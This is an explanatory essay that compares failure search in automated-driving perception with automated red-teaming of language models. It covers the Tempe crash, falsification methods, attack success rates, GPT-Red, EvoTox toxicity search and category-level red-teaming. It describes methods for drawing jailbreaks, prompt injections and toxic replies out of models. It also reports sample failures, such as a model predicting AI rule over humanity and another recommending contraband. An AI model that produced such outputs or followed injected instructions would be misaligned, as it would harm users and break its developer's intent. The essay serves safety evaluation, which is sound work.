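# Lessons from failure search in driving perception for automated red-teaming of language models

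## Two kinds of automated failure search and the questions they answer

Automated failure search uses an algorithm to look for inputs that make a system break one of its requirements. Engineers who test automated cars run these searches in simulators, where an optimiser varies the traffic, the light and the people in a scene until the simulated car hits something or comes too close. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, search over text, often using a second language model to write the inputs. The car engineers started earlier, and they use definitions from control engineering and aviation that distinguish whether a system can fail from how often it will. Those definitions may not carry over to language models as readily as the similarity between the two kinds of search suggests.

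### From a misread scene to a crash

In the usual design of an automated car, perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" or "truck". Prediction software estimates where each object will go. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and the brakes and steering follow that plan, so an error in the list can make the car brake or steer wrongly.

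The best-documented case is the crash of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object and a bicyclist, never predicted her path correctly and never slowed down for her. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software treated her as moving along the neighbouring lane in the car's direction when it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, and as standing still when it labelled her an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software also treated her as a new object, with no earlier track to extrapolate from.

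Perception errors were only one cause of the fatal crash. When the software detected that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained, and Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking that could only soften a crash. The system relied instead on the human operator to intervene, but she had been looking down at her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. A test of the image classifier alone would have caught the wrong labels but missed these other causes.

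In the standards for automated driving, a *triggering condition* is a circumstance in a scene that sets off a weakness of the system and can lead to harm. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road type, speed and weather. Low sun is an example of a triggering condition. In a defect investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies on cameras alone, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA looked at nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists glare and airborne obscurants as conditions in which the cameras degrade. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system gave no alert or gave one only immediately before the crash. NHTSA has raised these as concerns but has not yet found a defect, and its *Information Request ID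 EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still seeking data from Tesla in July.

### Red-teaming a language model

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it misbehave before its users or attackers do. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection gets a model to follow untrusted instructions that conflict with what its developer or user wants, such as instructions hidden in a web page that an AI agent reads during a task.

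At first people wrote the attacks by hand, and they could overlook whole kinds of attack. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but missed one, and had to take Tay down after users provoked it into sending racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) start from that case in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* and argue that human testers are too expensive to produce many tests, or very varied ones. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They found that models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. Wallace and colleagues add that a model trained on a limited stock of attacks soon overfits to their patterns and stays open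 to an attacker who adapts.

Engineers of driving systems adopted automated search for related reasons, and also because road tests put people at risk. Road tests come late in development, when failures have become rare. The possible inputs are also too numerous to list. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, point out that a colour camera with 1000 by 600 pixels can produce 256 to the power of 1.8 million different pictures.

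### The common structure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) describes the testing of cars, aircraft and robots in terms of a few components, which also apply reasonably well to the testing of language models.

| Part | Automated driving | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | The car's software, perception included | The target model, with its standing instructions and tools |
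| Environment | Simulated road, weather and other road users | The conversation, or the files, emails and web pages around an agent |
| Disturbance | A pedestrian's step, a change of light, sensor noise | A user's message, or an edit to one web page |
| Requirement | The car does not hit a pedestrian | The model does not send private data to a stranger |
| Failure oracle | A formula checked against the recorded run | A program, a classifier or another language model that judges the output |

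In the notation of Corso and colleagues, the tester chooses a disturbance **x**, usually a sequence of small changes over time. The simulator f turns **x** into a sequence of states f(**x**). A run fails when this sequence does not satisfy the requirement ψ, written f(**x**) ∉ ψ. The function p(**x**) gives the probability of each disturbance in the real environment.

This notation fits language models imperfectly in one respect. It gives each disturbance a single outcome, whereas a language model normally samples its words at random, so the same prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next. Perez and colleagues therefore write the target model as a probability distribution over replies. A "failing input" for a language model is one that fails some fraction of the time, and the tester has to decide how many times to run it before calling it failing.

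Both fields mostly do *black-box* testing, in which the tester feeds in inputs and watches outputs without reasoning about the internals. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, which covers large neural networks even for the people who built them. The alternative, formal verification, can prove that no failure exists, but it has to consider every possible execution and scales badly. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) mentions that black-box methods are also practical for language models because they work on any target model. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker's access as black-box, although the attacker often receives the probabilities that the target model assigned to its words, which an outsider might not get.

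### Three tasks with three answers

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. *Falsification* is the search for any disturbance that breaks the requirement:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing disturbance with the highest probability in the real environment:

$$\underset{\mathbf{x}}{\arg\max}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

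*Failure probability estimation* asks how often a disturbance drawn from p leads to a failure:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim p}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not, so its average is the share of failing runs.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ. A car meets people at a crosswalk ten million times, in six kinds of scene.

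| Scene at the crosswalk | Encounters in 10 million | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking, daylight | 8,000,000 | Car stops |
| Person walking, lit street at night | 1,952,999 | Car stops |
| Person with low sun behind them | 20,000 | Car fails to stop |
| Person pushing a bicycle at night | 15,000 | Car fails to stop |
| Person in heavy rain | 12,000 | Car fails to stop |
| Person carrying a large mirror | 1 | Car fails to stop |

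A falsification algorithm needs to return only one of the four failing scenes, so if it finds the mirror first, it can report that and stop. The most likely failure is the low sun. The failure probability is 47,001 in ten million, or about 0.47%, which cannot be worked out from any single scene. Repairing the mirror failure barely changes that figure. Repairing the low-sun failure lowers it to 0.27% and makes the bicycle the most likely failure. The failure probability also depends on the operational design domain. If the operator keeps the car off the road in heavy rain, the probability among the remaining encounters is 0.35%, with no change to the software.

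In *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Corso gave the practical reason for going beyond falsification. He said that in a city one can always find some pathological situation that makes an automated car crash, so designers learn little from the mere existence of a failure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that a good probability estimate also provides the other two answers, because it requires a picture of how all the failures are distributed. The reverse does not hold, since someone who knows only about the mirror, or only about the low sun, cannot calculate the 0.47% from it.

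Red-teamers of language models usually report a different quantity, the *attack success rate*. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, and define it as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. For one of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues define it as the percentage of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. If independent attempts each succeed one time in ten, the rate is 10% by the first definition and, with ten attempts per scenario, 65% by the second. The rate also depends on the evaluator. On the same 520 responses from one model, the evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

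The attack success rate can still be useful, but it is not P_fail, because it doesn't take into account p(**x**) for ordinary use. Results from Perez and colleagues show the difference. They prompted an attacker model to list questions one might ask someone, and a DeepMind chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of the half a million questions generated. After they trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, the same chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time. Even the 3.7% depends on which questions the attacker model tends to generate, and Perez and colleagues warn that failures on a few generated cases may be more frequent in deployment.

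### How the two fields got here

By 2011, control engineers had falsification tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo, which search for input signals that make a simulated controller violate a formal requirement. Cameras and learned classifiers made the input space far too large for this, and in 2017 Dreossi and colleagues proposed a way to narrow the search when testing an emergency braking system. Their method analyses the car as if its classifier were always right, then as if it were always wrong, to find the situations in which perception could decide the outcome. It searches for misread images only in those situations, then checks in the full simulation whether a misreading leads to a violation. In 2020, a survey by Corso and colleagues sorted a large literature into optimisation, path planning, reinforcement learning (including adaptive stress testing, which builds a likely failure step by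 step) and importance sampling, which estimates the probability of rare failures from a deliberately skewed sample. But the available tools still lagged behind the research in 2022, when Corso said that only one of nine offered most-likely failure analysis and only one other offered probability estimation. By 2023, Moss and colleagues were estimating the failure probability of a neural network that detects runways, to support the certification of a cargo aircraft.

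For language models, Perez and colleagues set the pattern in February 2022, with one model writing the inputs, the target model answering, and a classifier picking out the failures. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes later work, including a 2023 method that treats red-teaming as a search problem and uses Bayesian optimisation, the same family of technique that Moss and colleagues applied to runways that year. Other researchers optimised strings of characters directly, though Wallace and colleagues note that such methods often need access to the model's internals and transfer poorly to new models. In 2024 OpenAI used one model to generate attack goals and trained another to pursue them, and in December 2025 it described an attacker trained end to end against a web-browsing agent. GPT-Red followed in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a population of target models that were learning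 to resist it, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, it succeeded in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

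### Where the comparison could break

A person carrying a mirror at a crosswalk is unlikely but possible. An optimiser with full control over the pixels, however, can produce images that no camera will ever record, just as one that searches over characters can produce strings that no user will ever type. So in both fields it matters what keeps a search realistic.

The most likely failure and the failure probability have meaning only given some estimate of the distribution of inputs. After the Tempe crash, the city, at the NTSB's request, counted the people who passed the site in one day and found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists. Even that simple count was probably too high, since there was a musical event nearby. An equivalent count of everything people type into a chatbot would be much harder to make.

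The search itself can lack diversity. In the run of Perez and colleagues that passed 40%, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", so the many failures it found may reflect only one weakness. Even if a search returned realistic, varied failures, a developer would still need to know how much risk they imply for the people who use the system. Regulators and the public care about that question most, and it is the one a list of failures is least able to answer.

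## Keeping the search space realistic

A search can find a failure only if the failing input lies in its *search space*, the set of inputs that the tester lets it try, so the choice of space determines much of the result. In the crosswalk example, a search that varies only the light may find the failure with the low sun, but it cannot find the failures with the bicycle, the rain or the mirror. If the search can change every pixel of the camera image, its space contains all four failures, but it also contains vast numbers of images that no camera would record, and the search will probably return one of those first.

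### Emergency braking with three scene parameters

Dreossi and colleagues worked through this problem for an automatic emergency braking system, in a simulation of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The inputs were the car's starting speed (0 to 40 mph), its starting distance (0 to 60 metres) and every possible picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. Radar measured the distance, but only within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relied on a camera and a neural network that classifies pictures as containing a car or not.

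The requirement was that the car never hits the vehicle. They wrote it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time:

$$G\,(\neg(\text{dist}(t) \le 0))$$

Here G means "at all times", so the formula requires the distance to stay above zero throughout. The search tool was Breach, a *temporal-logic falsifier*. It turns the formula into a robustness score and searches for inputs that make the score negative. The score is positive when a run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it.

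Breach can search over speeds and distances, but not over all possible pictures. The researchers therefore ran it on the two simplified versions of the system described earlier, an optimistic one whose classifier is always right and a pessimistic one whose classifier is always wrong. Write U⁺ for the combinations of speed and distance that are safe in the optimistic version, and U⁻ for those that are safe in the pessimistic one. The *region of uncertainty* is then

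$$U_{\text{rou}} = U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$$

which means the combinations that are safe with perfect perception but unsafe with useless perception. Everywhere else, the outcome is the same whether the network is right or wrong.

A separate program examines the network alone to find misread pictures that belong to this region. It varies three numbers between 0 and 1 rather than individual pixels. These numbers set a car's sideways position on a desert highway, its distance and the brightness of the picture, and the program draws the matching picture. The researchers sampled 1,000 evenly spread combinations, recorded the network's answer to each and interpolated between them to get an approximate map of where the network overlooks the car. They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. On 300 randomly chosen pictures, the map's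 prediction differed from AlexNet's answer 8.7% of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time, so the map can guide the search but cannot replace the network.

The two programs exchange results through the distance, which appears in both search spaces. The researchers matched the two scales by hand, so that a starting distance of 40 metres, for example, corresponds to 0.2 on the picture's distance scale. When the network analysis finds misread pictures, it passes the matching distances back to Breach, which runs the full simulation with the real network. If no collision follows, the programs update the region and repeat the exchange until they find a collision or run out of computing time.

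With AlexNet in the system, this procedure found collisions, which have negative scores here:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Where the stationary car stands | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Left | 12.41 |

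As a check, the researchers kept the speed and distance of a collision but moved the stationary car to the left or right, where the map predicted that AlexNet would recognise it. The collision no longer happened, which is good evidence that AlexNet's failure to recognise the car had caused it.

Other misreadings did no harm. At 25 mph, a misreading led to a collision from 40 metres but not from 45. Inception-v3 made one mistake amid a cluster of correct answers, but the car was 4.88 metres away, a distance at which the braking system uses radar instead of the classifier. A test of the classifier alone would have counted this mistake as a failure.

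In another experiment, which used a driving simulator with cows on the road, they searched the network directly, without the optimistic and pessimistic versions. The network had reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. The search varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the strength of the red in the image, and most of the misread images it found made the car hit the cow.

Both experiments are small. The one with AlexNet used one background and one stationary vehicle, and the classifiers did not come from production cars. The results show that the method can connect a misread picture to a crash, but they provide little evidence of how often real braking systems fail.

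Part of the method may carry over to language models. Dreossi and colleagues suggest extending it to other software with learned components, and an AI agent is one example. A tester could assume that the model obeys every instruction planted in a web page, then check which of the agent's tools could do damage. If the agent can't send email, an instruction to email out private data is harmless, so the tester doesn't need to search for wordings that make the model follow it. This approach rules out much less for a plain chatbot, because the harmful thing is usually the reply itself.

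### Scene parameters and pixel changes

The three parameters keep the pictures close to what a camera might see and make the failures easy to describe. AlexNet recognised cars in either lane better than cars in the middle of the road, and Dreossi and colleagues concluded that its training data may have included too few pictures of cars in the middle. A developer can then collect more such pictures.

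A search over unrestricted pixel changes can also fool a classifier, often with a very small alteration. But the altered picture has no description like "car in the middle of a dim road", and it won't occur in real driving unless someone tampers with what the camera records. Such a picture does show that the classifier is fragile, which matters if an attacker can reach the camera feed.

Three hand-picked parameters make a very small space, and newer work tries to widen it without going back to pixels. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tests software that draws a map of the lanes from camera images. Its search tool, Mirage, works inside an image generator, where a small step changes the look of the scene instead of scattered pixels. The search starts from a real photograph, keeps the true road layout fixed and moves towards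 a specified change, such as a wet road. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies search to generated video. It searches over the path of one nearby vehicle, renders only the chosen path as video, and discards any scene in which the tested car could not have stayed safe by keeping to its original route.

### Strings, prompts and categories

A car engineer can rule out pictures that could not occur in the physical world, but a tester of language models cannot rule out strings this way because people can type anything. The limit has to come from what people actually write or from what an attacker can reach. OpenAI used the second kind of limit for GPT-Red. According to Appen's *GPT-Red: What OpenAI's Automated Red-Teamer Shows About Safety Evaluation* (2026), each training environment fixes what the attacker controls, such as one part of a web page or an email.

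Searches over text work at roughly three levels. The lowest level changes individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and may produce a string that no one could read aloud. The middle level rewrites whole messages and keeps them fluent. The highest level changes a description that fits many messages, such as "asks for travel advice in Russian". A failing description therefore covers many messages instead of a single string, although only some of them will produce the failure.

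Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, argue that attacks with random or unnatural segments fall outside everyday use. They built EvoTox, a tool that searches for ordinary-sounding prompts that draw toxic replies. It starts from one question, which a language model rewrites in five ways. The target model answers each version, and an automatic toxicity detector scores the answers. The version with the most toxic answer becomes the starting point for the next round, unless its score is lower than the current one. Ten rounds use 50 tests.

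On average, EvoTox drew more toxic replies than any of the methods it was compared with. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated a sample of replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Their ratings averaged 1.6 for replies to the original questions and 4.5 for replies to the rewritten ones.

To test whether the prompts seemed natural, Corbo and colleagues showed 81 people pairs of prompts from different methods and asked which was more fluent. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers favour EvoTox.

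| EvoTox compared with | Average preference | Agreement among raters (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreak templates | +0.50 | 0.18 |
| AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method | +0.13 | 0.15 |
| Questions drawn at random from the starting set | −0.14 | 0.07 |

A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the raters agreed only slightly. The advantage over the jailbreak templates is clear on average, but the one over AutoDAN is small. Ranking EvoTox, the random questions and the jailbreak templates by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, gave the same order as the raters' judgments.

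The raters were also not asked whether real users would write these prompts. They judged fluency, which the study defined as how easily and clearly a reader can take in a text. EvoTox starts from a published set of harmful questions and instructs its rewriting model to push towards replies that are racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or generally toxic. The resulting prompts can be fluent and still resemble messages from the users who try to provoke a model, rather than typical messages.

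### Abstractive red-teaming

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for descriptions of query categories, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They wanted to find violations that are rare but will still occur once a model has many users. They argue that fixed sets of test prompts are too small to catch these violations, and that methods that optimise a single prompt produce wording so specific that no user is likely to reproduce it.

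They began with 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets, about half of them from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message in ten short sentences about its content, style, tone and format. Any few of those sentences form a category that contains the message. They trained two language models on the resulting pairs of categories and messages. The *category generator* writes each category about as often as it occurs in the data. The *query generator* takes a category and writes messages that fit it. It plays the same role as the drawing program in the desert highway example, except that it can write any number of messages for one category, while the drawing program makes only one picture for each setting.

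Another model supplies the violation score. For each principle that the target model should follow, Rahn and colleagues trained a scoring model on pairs of exchanges, after a language model had judged which exchange in each pair violated the principle more. Given a query x and a reply y, it returns a number r(x, y), which is higher for worse violations. The score of a category c is the average over 16 queries from the query generator, each with one reply from the target model:

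$$R(c) = \frac{r(x_1, y_1) + r(x_2, y_2) + \dots + r(x_{16}, y_{16})}{16}$$

Averaging favours categories that cause trouble regularly over those that contain one lucky prompt.

A search that maximises this score has an easy way out, which is to find queries that simply ask for bad behaviour. A filter can block it. The filter gives each query a number f(x) for how innocent it is, and any query below a threshold τ gets a minimal score, whatever the reply:

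$$r_{f,\tau}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } f(x)\ge\tau\\ r_{\min} & \text{if } f(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

Xu and colleagues apply a comparable rule to driving by discarding scenes that leave the car no safe route. Both rules keep the search from collecting failures that anyone could have predicted.

The paper gives two search algorithms. *Category-Level RL* (CRL) uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator towards high-scoring categories. It does not train the query generator, which helps keep the messages within a category varied and natural. *Query-Category Iteration* (QCI), which involves no training, keeps the five worst exchanges found so far, asks a strong language model what their queries have in common, and uses the answer as the new category. It then tries queries that match only some of the category's attributes, along with queries from random categories, and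 updates the list of five.

Rahn and colleagues applied the approach to seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The twelve principles come from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published list of rules for the model's behaviour. They forbid, among other things, racism, sexism, support for illegal acts, advocacy of AI supremacy and claims to have a body or a life history.

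With the filter on, the search found failures on quite innocent requests. When asked in Chinese for a long timeline of future technology, Llama predicted that AI would rule humanity. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended contraband when asked for items useful in prison. When asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often described memories of its own childhood and parents.

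The numerical comparison is narrower. The baseline was random sampling, which draws categories from the untuned category generator and keeps the best one, much like a developer simply watching ordinary use. Each method could send up to 102,400 queries to the target model. The researchers ran all twelve principles on Llama and a subset on Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1-Mini. The table gives the average score of the best category each method found for two of the models.

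| Target model and principle | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama, illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama, religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

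Each principle has its own scoring model, so only scores for the same principle are comparable. Both algorithms beat random sampling in every setting. CRL usually ended with the highest score, although QCI did better on religious discrimination for all four models. QCI also reached good categories with fewer queries.

These numbers come from runs with the filter off, which weakens them as evidence about realistic failures. In one unfiltered example from the paper's appendix, which tests GPT-4.1-Mini on the principle against abusing the user, CRL's best category scored 9.1, against −1.5 for random sampling. That category had more than ten attributes, including explicit instructions to be rude and aggressive, with profanity in Spanish. QCI's category, which scored 3.4, also included requests for insults. The search is clearly good at raising the score, but the paper does not report how much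 better it does than random sampling when the queries have to be innocent.

CRL's training objective also doesn't account for how common a category is. A standard remedy is to penalize the generator for moving far from its starting point, but Rahn and colleagues left this penalty out because it made training unstable. CRL's high-scoring categories tend to be long, and when the researchers removed attributes at random from a five-part category that worked on Claude Opus 4.1, its score fell steadily. Longer descriptions fit fewer messages, so categories that produce failures more reliably are likely to come up for fewer users, and the score doesn't measure this trade-off.

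### Failures outside the search space

A realistic search space can miss failures that an unrestricted one would in principle include, because someone has to decide what counts as realistic. The desert-highway space could not have produced the Tempe crash, since it has no pedestrian, no bicycle and no label that changes from one moment to the next. The generators in the category search learned from opening messages, so the search is poorly suited to failures that need a long conversation or a document that an agent reads halfway through a task. It will also rarely produce kinds of requests that people began making only after researchers compiled the public datasets.

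Still, choosing the parameters does not let testers foresee the failures. Dreossi and colleagues made sideways position a parameter, and the search showed that AlexNet had trouble with the middle of the road. Rahn and colleagues report that a question about future technology is far more likely to bring out talk of AI supremacy when it is in Chinese and asks for a list. Each attribute is ordinary, but few testers would have thought to combine them. In driving, *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a search that spreads its attacks over different behaviours, so the types of attack come from the search rather than a handwritten list.

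But a search can only combine things that the tester has included. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* also traces 95.9% of the simulated collisions of one driving system, DiffusionDrive, to planning errors made while detection was reliable. A search limited to misread images would have missed nearly all of them. The compositional method partly avoids this problem because its optimistic version also reports crashes that happen with perfect perception, but only for the speeds and distances it covers.

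A wider space can also hide failures, because a search has a limited budget and goes where the score rises most easily. When Rahn and colleagues ran their search without the filter, the results often looked like users trying to jailbreak the model. The searches that found the prison list and the Spring Festival essay used the filter to exclude such prompts, although the wider space also contained both requests. Similarly, a search over free pixels could in theory arrive at a person pushing a bicycle, but it would probably find meaningless noise much sooner.

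This gives developers a reason to run several searches over different spaces, and to treat a search that finds no failures as evidence only about the space it covered. With text, they can change the space fairly easily by adjusting the filter's threshold τ. A low value lets in openly malicious queries, and a high value leaves only innocent ones.

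## Defining the input distribution

A search space does not specify how often each input occurs, and the most likely failure depends on those frequencies. In the crosswalk example, the most likely failure was low sun, with 20,000 encounters compared with 12,000 in heavy rain. If the same car moved to a city where 40,000 of the ten million encounters happened in heavy rain, replacing some of the daylight ones, rain would become the most likely failure. The failure probability would rise from 0.47% to 0.75%, although the software would be the same.

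Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a simpler example with a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both are correct for their own test sets, but to work out the program's accuracy in a particular place, they need to know the ratio of dogs to cats there. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the program would be right on 90.7% of cat and dog pictures taken at random there. Similarly, a claim that a chatbot misbehaves in 2% of conversations is incomplete until someone states which conversations.

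### Models of traffic and of perception errors

In driving, a *disturbance model* supplies the missing information, the probabilities p(**x**) used in the first section. Corso and colleagues note that testers can build this model from expert knowledge or learn it from data. They also let the probability of a disturbance depend on the situation, since a driver is more likely to brake, for example, when the car ahead is close.

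Wiesbrock's method uses expert judgement to define the input distribution for systems such as trains that detect obstacles on the track. The modeller lists the conditions that matter, such as weather, signals and crossing roads, and states how often each value occurs. The modeller then describes dependencies between conditions as functions (summer is warmer than winter, for example), and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. Entering these probabilities by hand would be impractical, because ten conditions with four values each have more than a million combinations.

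An expert can get the share of foggy days from weather records. It is much harder to guess how often a driver cuts in eight metres ahead at motorway speed, so engineers use recordings to model driver behaviour. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) fits such a model to a large collection of recordings of ordinary driving and tests it on a simulated multi-lane highway. The simulated drivers choose their actions at random, with the frequencies that human drivers showed under the same conditions in the recordings.

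Small errors in these frequencies add up over a long simulation, until the simulated traffic stops resembling the recorded traffic. Yan and colleagues therefore model vehicle movement as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, and adjust the simulated drivers' behaviour until the chain's long-run distribution matches the distribution in real traffic.

Some invented numbers show why the adjustment matters. Suppose a driver is either close to the car ahead or far from it. Each second, a driver who is far away moves close with probability 0.05, and a driver who is close drops back with probability 0.20. Over a long drive, the share of time spent close is

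$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.20} = 20\%$$

If the model uses 0.06 instead of 0.05, the share becomes 23%. The error in any single second is tiny, but the simulated drivers spend about 15% more time in the position where they can run into someone.

The model also has to extrapolate to the rarest behaviour, because the recordings contain few examples of it. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares extrapolating with a Gaussian (bell curve), under which extreme behaviour becomes vanishingly rare, and with a shifted power law, under which it stays rare but much less so. In large simulations, the shifted power law gave crash rates consistent with real ones for both human drivers and automated vehicles, while the Gaussian gave rates that were significantly too low, which would make a car look safer than it is.

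Once such a model exists, the crash rate has a definite meaning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, let **x** stand for the starting positions and speeds of all vehicles together with every later action of the surrounding ones. With A for a crash, the rate is

$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim P(\mathbf{x})}\left[P(A \mid \mathbf{x})\right]$$

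This is the failure probability from the first section, except that a given traffic situation may now lead to a crash only some of the time. It cannot be estimated from hand-picked scenarios because, as *TeraSim* (2025) explains, they do not occur in the test at the same frequency as on the road. A tester who concentrates on strange scenes could also miss most of the risk. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes of automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

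For perception, engineers can also model the errors directly. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write the world as the car perceives it as

$$\tilde{\mathcal{W}} = \mathcal{W} + \mathcal{E}$$

where 𝒲 is the true list of surrounding objects and ℰ is the error. Their *perception error model* takes the true list and returns one with errors like those of a real system, for example a missing cyclist or a car in slightly the wrong place. The planning software then reacts to the flawed list, and the tester doesn't need to render any camera images.

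Piazzoni and colleagues wrote their earlier error models by hand, but for this one they estimated the errors from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using the open-source driving software Apollo. They used the approach to compare a camera, a lidar and the two combined in three urban scenarios. They note that most other models of this kind use private datasets, so nobody can compare them directly. OpenAI's work on chatbots has had the same problem.

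### What the operational design domain adds

The operational design domain determines which conditions the distribution has to cover. A model of highway traffic has no pedestrians at crosswalks, so a crash rate based on it applies only to highways. Liu and colleagues therefore use both recorded driving and a specific domain to build their traffic model.

The description of a narrow system's domain can be short. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example for software that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts limited the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Roads need a far longer description. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* notes that no existing vocabulary for road conditions is guaranteed to be complete, and that a very detailed description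 can become too large to work with. It suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it affects the vehicle, partly on the basis of operating experience.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from operating data instead. This can pick up dependencies between conditions that experts would not think to write down, and engineers can update the domain as new data arrive. But the data only cover conditions that someone has already recorded.

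A domain alone doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. A rule that the car drives only in dry weather removes the rain from the crosswalk example, but it doesn't determine whether low sun is more common than bicycles at night.

### Replaying real conversations

The input distribution is much harder to define for a general-purpose chatbot. The input includes the whole conversation so far, the *system prompt* (standing instructions from the company running the product), and whatever the model's tools return. The developer does not fix the users, their languages, the instructions or the tools in advance, and experts have nothing like weather records to consult. Rahn and colleagues' category generator contains a rough distribution, but only of opening messages.

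The fullest answer so far comes from OpenAI, which has real conversations to draw on. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes *deployment simulation*, which replays the openings of real conversations to an unreleased model and measures how it answers. The method samples from the input distribution instead of describing it.

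The procedure starts with recent conversations between users and a deployed model, Y. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. The remaining part, called the *prefix*, may contain several exchanges. The unreleased model, X, then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, a language model with fixed instructions labels whether each reply shows it.

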